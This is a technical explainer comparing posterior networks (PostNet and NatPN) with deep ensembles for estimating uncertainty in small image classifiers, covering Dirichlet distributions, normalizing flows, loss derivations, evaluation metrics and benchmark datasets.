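# Posterior networks compared with deep ensembles for uncertainty estimation on small image classifiers

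## Uncertainty in image classifiers, and how ensembles measure it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, and they return these probabilities for any picture, even one that belongs to no class on the list. Uncertainty estimation tries to score how reliable each prediction is. A hospital could use the scores to pass doubtful scans to a radiologist, and a developer could use them to decide which new pictures are worth paying someone to label.

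Deep ensembles are the standard method for estimating uncertainty. A developer trains several networks separately on the same task and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree, which multiplies memory and computation by the number of networks. Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, aim to produce a comparable estimate from one run of one network. They estimate how densely the training data covers the region where the new image's features fall. Comparing the two methods requires some care about what "uncertainty" means, because an ordinary classifier's probabilities mix two kinds of it.

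### What softmax probabilities leave out

Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. The last layer of the network computes one score per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

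These probabilities always sum to one over "cat" and "dog", so the classifier must divide all the probability between those two classes, even for the bird. If the bird's shape or colouring happens to push the cat logit 4.6 above the dog logit, the output is 99% cat. The output depends only on the gap between the logits, because adding a constant to every logit cancels in the fraction. Logits of 5.6 and 1.0 therefore give 99%, and so do logits of 105.6 and 101.0. *MedFormer-UR* (2026), a paper on medical image classification, similarly argues that softmax probabilities express a relative preference among classes and leave out how much evidence supports it.

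Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the size of the problem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network gave its top class an average probability of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images. The average was still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise.

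They also proved that extreme confidence far from the data follows from the architecture. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative values with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\beta$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. Each logit then has the form $\beta\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, so the gap between the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ and the others grows without limit, and that class's softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the region. Temperature scaling, the usual correction that divides all logits by one constant after training, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit after the division.

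Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the construction on random noise. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still classified 99.9% of them with confidence above 95%. A network whose outputs depend on distance to stored training points instead approaches equal class probabilities far from the data. Density-based methods try to give deep networks the same behaviour.

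Low confidence is just as hard to interpret. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that, with two classes, an output near 0.5 can come from a region where the classes overlap or from one with too little training data. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, the usual summary of how spread out a set of probabilities is, has the same ambiguity. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that high entropy may indicate an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data, or only an ambiguous input similar to the training data.

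*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduces Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that adds digits with several plausible readings to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Softmax entropy correctly separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. On pictures of clothing, which the networks had not seen in training, the entropy took arbitrary values that overlapped with those of the digits. The same clothing picture could get a low entropy from one network and a high one from another trained on the same data. This instability is a defect in a single network, but an ensemble can use the disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty.

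Researchers largely agree on this diagnosis. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar statements from papers published between 2016 and 2024. Pearce and colleagues defended softmax confidence in 2021, although Mukhoti and colleagues note that a density measure did better in Pearce's own experiments. Plain softmax remains hard to beat at the narrower task of picking out likely mistakes on familiar images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared more than twenty methods and found a single ordinary network "highly competitive" at this task.

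### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Softmax outputs do not separate aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, a blurred scan, or a wrong label. More training examples of the same kind would not remove it, because even someone who knew the true class probabilities could not predict the label of such an image with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The training set may have been small or left out some region of possible images, or training may have settled on one of many solutions that fit the data.

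Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the model receives as input. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell in that time and others don't, and more sales records wouldn't change that. But adding the location as an input removes much of this seemingly irreducible uncertainty. Similarly, a sharper camera reduces the uncertainty in classifying a blurred digit.

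Mukhoti and colleagues checked the definitions by training a ResNet-18 on growing portions of Dirty-MNIST. As the training data grew, the estimated density of the network's features, their proxy for epistemic certainty, rose, while softmax entropy stayed roughly constant. They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs that the data source could produce. A picture of a shoe has no true probabilities over the ten digits, so any "aleatoric" score computed for it doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty.

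### A distribution over probabilities

To keep the two kinds apart, a model has to output more than one list of class probabilities. It can output a distribution over such lists, and the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. For $K$ classes it has one positive number per class, the concentration $\alpha_k$, and its density at a list of probabilities $p$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k,$$

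where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to all positive numbers. The mean and variance of each class probability are

$$\mathbb{E}[p_k] = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_k] = \frac{\alpha_k(\alpha_0-\alpha_k)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

The ratios of the concentrations fix the mean, and their sum fixes how tightly the distribution gathers around it.

*A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* works through an example with a three-sided die. Someone who knows nothing about the die starts from Dir(1,1,1), under which all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Each roll adds one to the concentration of the side that came up, so one roll of each side gives Dir(2,2,2) and 199 of each give Dir(200,200,200). Both have a mean of 1/3 per side. For Dir(2,2,2) the variance is $(1/3)(2/3)/7 \approx 0.032$, a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the true probability of a side could easily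 be 0.15 or 0.5. For Dir(200,200,200) the divisor is 601 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so the observer is nearly sure that the die is fair. In a classifier, Dir(2,2,2) corresponds to an unfamiliar image and Dir(200,200,200) to a familiar but ambiguous one. A common summary is vacuity, the number of classes divided by $\alpha_0$, which is 1 before the first roll, 0.5 for Dir(2,2,2) and 0.005 for Dir(200,200,200).

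An image classifier cannot count repeated observations of the same image, because almost every image is unique. A posterior network instead computes pseudo-counts from the density of training data near the image's features.

If a network sets $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the mean of its Dirichlet distribution is the softmax output. Adding 4.6 to each of three logits changes Dir(2,2,2) to Dir(200,200,200) but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it does not control the total $\alpha_0$. Ulmer (2021) warns in *A Survey on Evidential Deep Learning for Single-Pass Uncertainty Estimation* that standard training gives a network no particular reason to produce the idealized textbook distributions, which have a sharp peak for ambiguous images and a flat surface for unfamiliar ones.

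### How a deep ensemble works

An ensemble approximates a distribution over probabilities more crudely, with a handful of samples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method that is still in use. It trains $M$ networks, with five suggested, each from its own random starting weights and on the whole training set in its own random order. Because the training loss has many solutions, this randomness is enough for the networks to reach different ones. The paper also tested bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. Bagging made results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The original method also included an optional step, training on slightly perturbed images.

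At test time every member processes the image, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$. The entropy of that average is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the individual members' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the members' average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the joint prediction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$, and represents epistemic uncertainty. This average divergence is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. It is also the mutual information between the label and the choice of member.

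Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two classes. If both members output (0.5, 0.5), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the disagreement is 0 and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one member instead outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total is still 0.693. But each member's entropy is only $-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$, so the remaining 0.637 is disagreement. Heiss and colleagues compare the two cases to a group of doctors who all decline to make a diagnosis and a group who make contradictory ones. A patient would act differently in each case, even though the averaged opinion is the same.

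Both members could also output (0.99, 0.01) for the bird, in which case the ensemble would report a total uncertainty of 0.056 and no disagreement. The method does not rule this out. It relies on separately trained networks making different errors on unfamiliar inputs, which they mostly do. Hein's theorem implies that every member is nearly certain far from the data, but not that they are all certain of the same class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on digits and tested it on pictures of letters, and found that the entropy of the average prediction rose with the number of members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

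The same split applies to a Dirichlet distribution, which behaves like an ensemble with infinitely many members. Ulmer gives the mean entropy in closed form, with $\psi$ for the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big).$$

The total uncertainty is $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ for both dice. For Dir(2,2,2), 0.950 of this is aleatoric and 0.149 is epistemic. For Dir(200,200,200), the values are 1.097 and 0.002. The epistemic values are in the right order, but even Dir(1,1,1), which represents complete ignorance, has an epistemic value of only 0.265, while its vacuity is 1. Because the amount of "epistemic uncertainty" depends heavily on the formula, comparisons between methods should be based on how well each score ranks images, not on its size.

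An ensemble's disagreement also depends on training choices usually made for other reasons. Heiss and colleagues point out that batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout all change how much the members differ, and that too much regularisation typically inflates the aleatoric term while shrinking the epistemic one. Adjusting a single temperature can only move both terms in the same direction. Heiss and colleagues instead fit two constants on held-out data, one that rescales each member's logits and one that scales the differences between members, and they tested this method on text classification. Wimmer and colleagues showed in 2023 that using entropy to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic terms violates several properties one would want from such a split. Other researchers have since proposed versions based on variance or distance, but most benchmarks still use entropy.

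### Measures of quality

No dataset comes with the correct uncertainty for each image, so researchers judge the estimates indirectly. They start with accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest probability, because better uncertainty estimates are of little value if a method gets them by classifying less accurately.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both measure the quality of the full set of predicted probabilities, and lower is better for both. NLL is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. A probability of 0.7 contributes 0.36 and one of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. It penalizes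 confident errors less heavily, since a single image can score at most 2. Some papers, including Lakshminarayanan et al., divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes the figures for CIFAR-10 ten times smaller.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, showed that the ranking of methods by log-likelihood can reverse when each method uses its best temperature, and they argue that only this comparison is fair. At those temperatures, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.95, which means that much of the apparent improvement in uncertainty estimation on familiar images is an improvement in classification.

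Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right: of all the images with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ test images into bins $B_1, B_2, \dots$ by confidence and averages the gaps,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If 1,000 of 10,000 images fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, that bin adds 0.005 to the ECE. ECE is popular but weak. It uses only the top class, its value depends on the binning, and its statistical bias differs between models, according to Ashukha and colleagues. A model that gives every class a probability of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set has an ECE of zero, even though its useless predictions are the same for every image.

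The standard measure of how well a model detects unfamiliar images is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Hein's CIFAR-10 network was overconfident on images of house numbers, with an average confidence of 80%, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.850 because its average confidence on familiar images was higher. A model can therefore rank images tolerably well by uncertainty even when its confidence values are unreliable.

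Ranking images by total entropy rather than by disagreement alone makes less difference than the theory of the two uncertainties would suggest. For ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues got 0.977 with total entropy and 0.972 with disagreement when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and 0.921 and 0.913 when they were the more similar images of CIFAR-100. They attribute the small differences to the benchmarks, which contain few ambiguous images that would also have high total entropy and so be mistaken for unfamiliar ones.

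The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) combines precision, the share of flagged images that are OOD, with recall, the share of OOD images that get flagged. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the mix of OOD and familiar images. With 26,032 house numbers and 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 0.72 if the house numbers count as the positives, and 0.28 if the familiar images do. Hofman and colleagues avoid this by cutting the larger set to the size of the smaller one.

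The accuracy-rejection curve measures selective prediction, in which a model may decline to classify the cases it is most uncertain about. One sorts the test images by uncertainty, discards a growing share of the most uncertain, and plots the accuracy on the rest. With a good uncertainty score, the curve climbs quickly, and the area under it summarizes the result in one number. Ashukha and colleagues prefer this to an AUROC for detecting mistakes, because models make different mistakes and their AUROCs are therefore computed on different detection tasks. On easy data, though, the area leaves little room to distinguish methods. In tests by Hofman and colleagues, a single ResNet-18 already scores 0.993 on CIFAR-10, so any improvement shows up only in the third decimal place.

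### Datasets, and what counts as small

Six datasets carry most of the evidence. The image counts come from Hofman and colleagues, except for CIFAR-10-C, which their benchmark does not use.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grey handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, 10 classes | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | Familiar data for the smallest networks |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32, 10 classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Main familiar dataset |
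| CIFAR-100 | Same format, 100 other classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Near-OOD test for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View, 32×32, 10 classes | 73,257 training, 26,032 test | Far-OOD test for CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage, in five strengths | 10,000 per type and strength | Familiar classes under corruption |
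| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation | Check at larger scale |

Near-OOD images resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which includes trucks, the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD. Far-OOD images don't resemble the training data and are usually easier to detect. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as fog. These images still belong to their original classes, so the classifier's confidence should fall as much as its accuracy does.

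"Small" describes both the networks and the images. The smallest networks are convolutional networks with a few layers, such as LeNet, an early digit-reading design whose original version has about 60,000 adjustable weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, and WideResNet-28-10, a shallower but much wider relative of the deepest ResNets, has about 36 million. Developers train all of these from scratch on 28×28 or 32×32 images. Hofman and colleagues adapt ResNet-18 to these image sizes by using a smaller first filter and removing an early step that would shrink the image. Training one such network takes them about 30 minutes on a single data-centre processor.

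The larger-scale check uses ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, fewer than WideResNet-28-10, so the increase in scale comes from larger images, more classes and more data. Hofman and colleagues start every ResNet-50 from the same published ImageNet weights and train it for 20 further epochs, or passes through the data. The ensemble members therefore lack the separate random starts of the original recipe and differ only through the randomness of the further training. They may well disagree less than members trained from scratch.

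## How a posterior network turns feature density into a Dirichlet distribution

A posterior network computes its Dirichlet distribution using an old Bayesian rule for learning from counts. The rule applies to a single variable with several possible values. The network applies it separately to each image, using estimated counts instead of real ones.

### Learning from counts

With the three-sided die, each roll added one to the concentration of the side that came up. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the starting belief about the probabilities $p_c$ is a Dirichlet distribution with concentrations $\beta_c$, and each side $c$ then comes up $N_c$ times. For given $p_c$, the probability of that record is $\prod_c p_c^{N_c}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting density, and the exponents add:

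$$\prod_c p_c^{N_c} \times \prod_c p_c^{\beta_c-1} = \prod_c p_c^{\beta_c+N_c-1}.$$

The result is proportional to another Dirichlet density, with concentrations $\beta_c + N_c$. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen show in *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) that the same step works for class labels.

If the first side of a three-sided die comes up seven times, the second twice and the third never, a flat prior of $\beta_c = 1$ gives Dir(8,3,1). The mean probabilities are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The third side keeps some probability because nine rolls are weak evidence against it. If the first side came up 700 times, the second 200 times and the third still never, the third side's probability would be about 0.001.

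### One update per image

Counting works for the die because every roll is evidence about the same three probabilities. Images rarely repeat, so Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, use pseudo-counts instead. Their model, PostNet, sets

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c), \qquad z = f(x).$$

The encoder $f$ turns the image $x$ into a latent vector $z$, a short list of features distinct from the logits $z_k$ of a softmax classifier. The Dirichlet concentration for class $c$ is $1 + N_c\,p(z \mid c)$, where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $p(z \mid c)$ is the estimated density of the class's features at $z$. The 1 is the flat prior, and the product $N_c\,p(z \mid c)$ is the pseudo-count. Pseudo-counts cannot be negative, so no concentration falls below 1. This excludes Dirichlet distributions that put most of their mass near several corners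 of the simplex, where one class is nearly certain but it is unclear which.

PostNet has no softmax layer, so the pseudo-counts also do the classifying. Let $N$ be the total number of training images, $K$ the number of classes and $p(z)$ the density of all training features together. Since class $c$ makes up $N_c/N$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives $N_c\,p(z \mid c) = N\,p(z)\,p(c \mid z)$. The mean prediction is then

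$$\mathbb{E}[p_c] = \frac{1 + N\,p(z)\,p(c \mid z)}{K + N\,p(z)}.$$

Where the feature density $p(z)$ is high, the prior has little effect and the prediction approaches $p(c \mid z)$, the class proportions among training features at that point. The predicted probability of every class approaches $1/K$ as the density falls to zero. A softmax classifier has no counterpart to $p(z)$, so it cannot use low density to return its prediction to uniform.

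### From pixels to latent features

A forward pass starts with the encoder, which by default returns six numbers per image. For images, Charpentier and colleagues used a small network of three convolutional and three fully connected layers, or a larger standard design such as VGG16 or a ResNet.

The latent space is deliberately limited to six dimensions because density estimation gets harder quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Flows fitted directly to pixels had already failed at this task. Glow, for example, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Training for classification also steers the encoder towards features relevant to the classes. Charpentier and colleagues found that a latent dimension no larger than the number of classes was enough, and that results got worse when the dimension was too high.

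The network then applies batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each feature to have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 over a batch of training images. Charpentier and colleagues report that this stabilizes training, because it puts the features where the flows have usable density.

A flow starts from a standard Gaussian, whose density in six dimensions is $(2\pi)^{-3} \approx 0.0040$ at the centre and about $8 \times 10^{-25}$ at a distance of 10. For a class with 5,000 images, the pseudo-count is 5,000 times the density. At a distance of 10 that is effectively zero, so the loss gives the encoder almost no signal about which way to move the features. Normalized features typically lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$, where the density is 0.0002 and the pseudo-count is about 1, which is large enough for training.

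### The radial flow

To get the density of each class at $z$, PostNet uses one normalizing flow per class. Each flow is a chain of radial layers, a design that Rezende and Mohamed proposed in 2015. A radial layer moves every point directly towards or away from a centre $z_0$:

$$g(z) = z + \frac{b}{a + r}\,(z - z_0), \qquad r = \lVert z - z_0 \rVert.$$

The number $a > 0$ sets how widely the effect spreads, and $b$ sets its strength and direction. As long as $b > -a$, the layer maps no two points to the same place, so it is invertible.

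To find the density at $z$, the flow sends $z$ through the layer, looks up the standard Gaussian density at the point of arrival, and multiplies by the factor by which the layer stretches volume near $z$:

$$p(z \mid c) = \mathcal{N}(g(z);\, 0, I)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|,$$

$$\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a+r}\right)^{H-1}\left(1 + \frac{ab}{(a+r)^2}\right),$$

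where $H$ is the number of latent dimensions. The last factor is the stretch along the line through the centre. The layer changes the distance $r$ to $r + br/(a+r)$, and the derivative of that expression is $1 + ab/(a+r)^2$. In each of the other $H-1$ directions, lengths grow by $1 + b/(a+r)$. With several layers, the flow passes $z$ through all of them and multiplies their determinants.

A single layer with $H = 6$, $a = b = 1$ and its centre at the origin doubles lengths in all six directions at the centre, so the determinant there is 64 and the density rises from 0.0040 to 0.26. At a distance of $\sqrt{6}$ the density falls from 0.00020 to 0.00011, and at a distance of 5 it falls to about a fortieth of its former value. The layer concentrates density around the centre and reduces it farther out, and the density still integrates to one. A negative $b$ lowers the density at the centre instead,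 and several layers with different centres can produce irregular shapes.

PostNet uses six radial flow layers per class by default. Each layer has eight parameters, the six coordinates of $z_0$ plus $a$ and $b$, for a total of 48 per class. Charpentier and colleagues report 80 per class. Either total is negligible beside the 138 million weights they cite for VGG16. They also tried mixtures of Gaussians, which trained less stably, and inverse autoregressive flows, which are more flexible. Neither type of flow clearly performed better than the other, and they chose radial flows partly for their compactness.

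The density must integrate to one because nothing else in the model holds down the evidence in empty regions. The training set contains no images there, so an unconstrained network could return large pseudo-counts for them without any penalty. With a normalized density, the pseudo-counts of class $c$ integrate to exactly $N_c$ over the latent space:

$$\int N_c\,p(z \mid c)\,dz = N_c.$$

The flow's density must integrate to one, so raising it around training features lowers it elsewhere. PostNet can therefore learn to assign low evidence to unfamiliar features from in-distribution images alone, whereas Prior Networks, an earlier family of Dirichlet models, rely on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples during training.

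### A worked forward pass

If three classes have 5,000 training images each and the flows return densities of 0.02, 0.0001 and 0 for a new image, the pseudo-counts are 100, 0.5 and 0. The concentrations are then 101, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 103.5. The mean prediction for the first class is $101/103.5 \approx 0.98$, and the vacuity is $3/103.5 \approx 0.03$. The Dirichlet variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.015 for the top probability. The table shows this image and three others.

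| Position of the image's features | Densities | Concentrations | Mean prediction | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside class 1 | 0.02, 0.0001, 0 | 101, 1.5, 1 | 0.976, 0.014, 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Where classes 1 and 2 overlap | 0.02, 0.02, 0 | 101, 101, 1 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.005 | 0.01 |
| At the thin edge of class 1 | 0.0002, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Far from all classes | all near 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | near 1 |

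Charpentier and colleagues illustrate the overlap, a case of aleatoric uncertainty, with a digit that could be a 0 or a 6.

At the thin edge, all the training features nearby belong to class 1, so $p(c \mid z)$ is 1 for that class. The mean prediction is only 0.5 because the evidence amounts to one label. High confidence therefore requires high density. With ten classes and a pseudo-count of $n$ for one class and zero for the others, the top probability is $(1+n)/(10+n)$. A confidence of 90% requires a pseudo-count of 80, and 99% requires 890.

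PostNet computes several uncertainty scores from the same concentrations. The aleatoric score is the highest mean probability. The epistemic score, used to detect OOD images, is the sum $\alpha_0$, and a low value indicates an unfamiliar image. Vacuity depends only on this sum, so it ranks images the same way.

To find likely mistakes among familiar images, Charpentier and colleagues use the largest single concentration as the epistemic score. In the table, this score is 101 for both the image well inside class 1 and the image in the overlap, although a guess in the overlap would be wrong about half the time. Only the aleatoric score distinguishes the two images.

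### The loss

The encoder and the flows usually learn together, by gradient descent on a single loss. For an image with true class $y$, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\ln p_y] \;-\; \lambda\, H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy averaged over class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the loss when the distribution has higher entropy, meaning it is more spread out.

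Both terms have closed forms, so training requires no sampling. The starting point is the constant that normalizes the Dirichlet density,

$$B(\alpha) = \int \prod_c p_c^{\alpha_c-1}\,dp = \frac{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}.$$

Differentiating the integral with respect to $\alpha_y$ brings a factor of $\ln p_y$ inside it. Dividing by $B(\alpha)$ turns the result into an average over the Dirichlet distribution, so $\mathbb{E}[\ln p_y]$ is the derivative of $\ln B(\alpha)$, which is $\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(\alpha_0)$, with the same $\psi$ (the digamma function) as in the formula for the mean entropy. The expected cross-entropy is therefore

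$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y] = \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y).$$

Applying the same identity to the logarithm of the whole density gives the entropy:

$$H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)) = \ln B(\alpha) + (\alpha_0 - K)\,\psi(\alpha_0) - \sum_c (\alpha_c - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_c).$$

The appendix of the PostNet paper mistakenly reverses the sign of the first term in the loss and gives the reciprocal of the Dirichlet density's normalizing constant. An implementation that minimized the first term as printed would reduce the evidence for the correct class.

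Ordinary cross-entropy is 1.099 for both Dir(2,2,2) and Dir(200,200,200), but the expected cross-entropy is 1.283 for the first and 1.100 for the second. Expected cross-entropy falls as evidence accumulates even when the mean stays the same, so minimizing it also trains $\alpha_0$.

The entropy term has the opposite effect. With $\lambda = 1$, the two terms balance as Bayes' rule requires. For a single image and three classes, the loss is then lowest at Dir(2,1,1), the flat prior plus one label. Charpentier and colleagues derive the loss with $\lambda = 1$, as a standard objective of approximate Bayesian inference, but in their experiments they set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$ and report that the choice had little effect on the results.

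That weight changes which Dirichlet distribution minimises the loss. Dividing $L$ by $\lambda$ leaves its minimum in the same place and gives the loss for $1/\lambda$ identical labels with an entropy weight of 1. Each training image, taken alone, therefore pulls the concentration of its true class towards 100,001 instead of 2.

The entropy term has little effect on the loss in the worked example. Moving from Dir(1,1,1) to Dir(101,1.5,1) lowers the expected cross-entropy from 1.5 to 0.025 if class 1 is correct. The entropy falls from −0.69 to −6.92, which adds only 0.00006 to the loss. The loss also pushes the correct class's parameter towards 100,001 whether an image lies in a crowded region or an isolated one. The evidence is tied to the amount of data by the requirement that each flow's density integrate to one.

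### The certainty budget

Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. The dataset has a budget of $N$, of which each class receives $N_c$, and the flow for each class distributes $N_c$ over the latent space. Most of the budget goes to regions with many training features, which leaves little for other regions. More data increases the budget, and with no data the model returns the flat prior everywhere.

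This argument applies to a fixed encoder and fixed flows. During training, the encoder moves the features while the flows learn their density, and density depends on the scale of the latent space. Suppose the encoder halves all distances between the features of one class. In six dimensions, the features then occupy $1/64$ of the volume, so a flow fitted to them can return 64 times the density. A pseudo-count of 100 would become 6,400 with no new images, while the integral of the pseudo-count over the latent space would still be 5,000.

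A pseudo-count is therefore a number of images per unit of latent volume, and the encoder determines the scale of the latent space. Batch normalization does not prevent contraction, because it acts on all classes together and the region occupied by each class can still shrink. Contraction also lowers the loss. Going from Dir(101,1,1) to Dir(201,1,1) halves the expected cross-entropy of a correctly classified image, from 0.020 to 0.010. Whether the budget is still meaningful after joint training is a theoretical question, but it also matters in practice, because Hofman and colleagues found PostNet among the worst methods at detecting far-OOD images on ImageNet.

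### The Natural Posterior Network

PostNet handles only classification and needs a separate flow for each class, so ImageNet would require 1,000 flows. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) introduced NatPN, a model without either restriction. NatPN estimates which class an image belongs to separately from how much evidence there is.

A linear layer with a softmax turns the latent vector into class probabilities $\chi_c$, and a single flow estimates the density $p(z)$ of all the features together. For classification with a flat prior, the concentrations are

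$$\alpha_c = 1 + n\,\chi_c, \qquad n = N_H\,p(z).$$

This has the same form as PostNet's $1 + N\,p(z)\,p(c \mid z)$, but uses the softmax output instead of $p(c \mid z)$ and a chosen budget $N_H$ instead of $N$, the number of training images. The mean prediction, $(1 + n\chi_c)/(K+n)$, is a weighted average of the flat prior and the softmax output.

Suppose the softmax output is (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). With evidence $n = 100$, the concentrations are 99, 2.5 and 1.5, and the top predicted probability is 0.96. With the same softmax output and $n = 0.001$, the top predicted probability is 0.334. The linear layer may be as overconfident far from the data as any softmax classifier, but this has little effect on the prediction as long as the density is low there.

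The budget needed a new rule because densities shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions, $H$. If features follow a standard Gaussian, the average density at a feature is $(4\pi)^{-H/2}$, which is 0.0005 for $H = 6$ and $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ for $H = 16$. With 50,000 training images as the budget, the average evidence for $H = 16$ would be 0.00008, and even familiar images would get almost uniform predictions. Charpentier and colleagues therefore tried budgets that grow exponentially with $H$: $e^{H/2}$, $e^H$ and $(4\pi)^{H/2}$. The largest is about 620 million for $H = 16$ and makes the average evidence in the Gaussian case equal to 1.

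They found these budgets more stable than a budget of 1 or of $N$, though their MNIST tests show that training can compensate for a small budget. With four latent dimensions and eight radial layers, a budget of 1 gave an accuracy of only 61.9%, against 99.3% with a budget of $N$. With sixteen dimensions, a budget of 1 gave 99.5%. The encoder probably compensated by contracting the features, since halving distances in sixteen dimensions multiplies the density by 65,536. With the more stable budgets, NatPN's evidence is no longer even nominally a count of training images.

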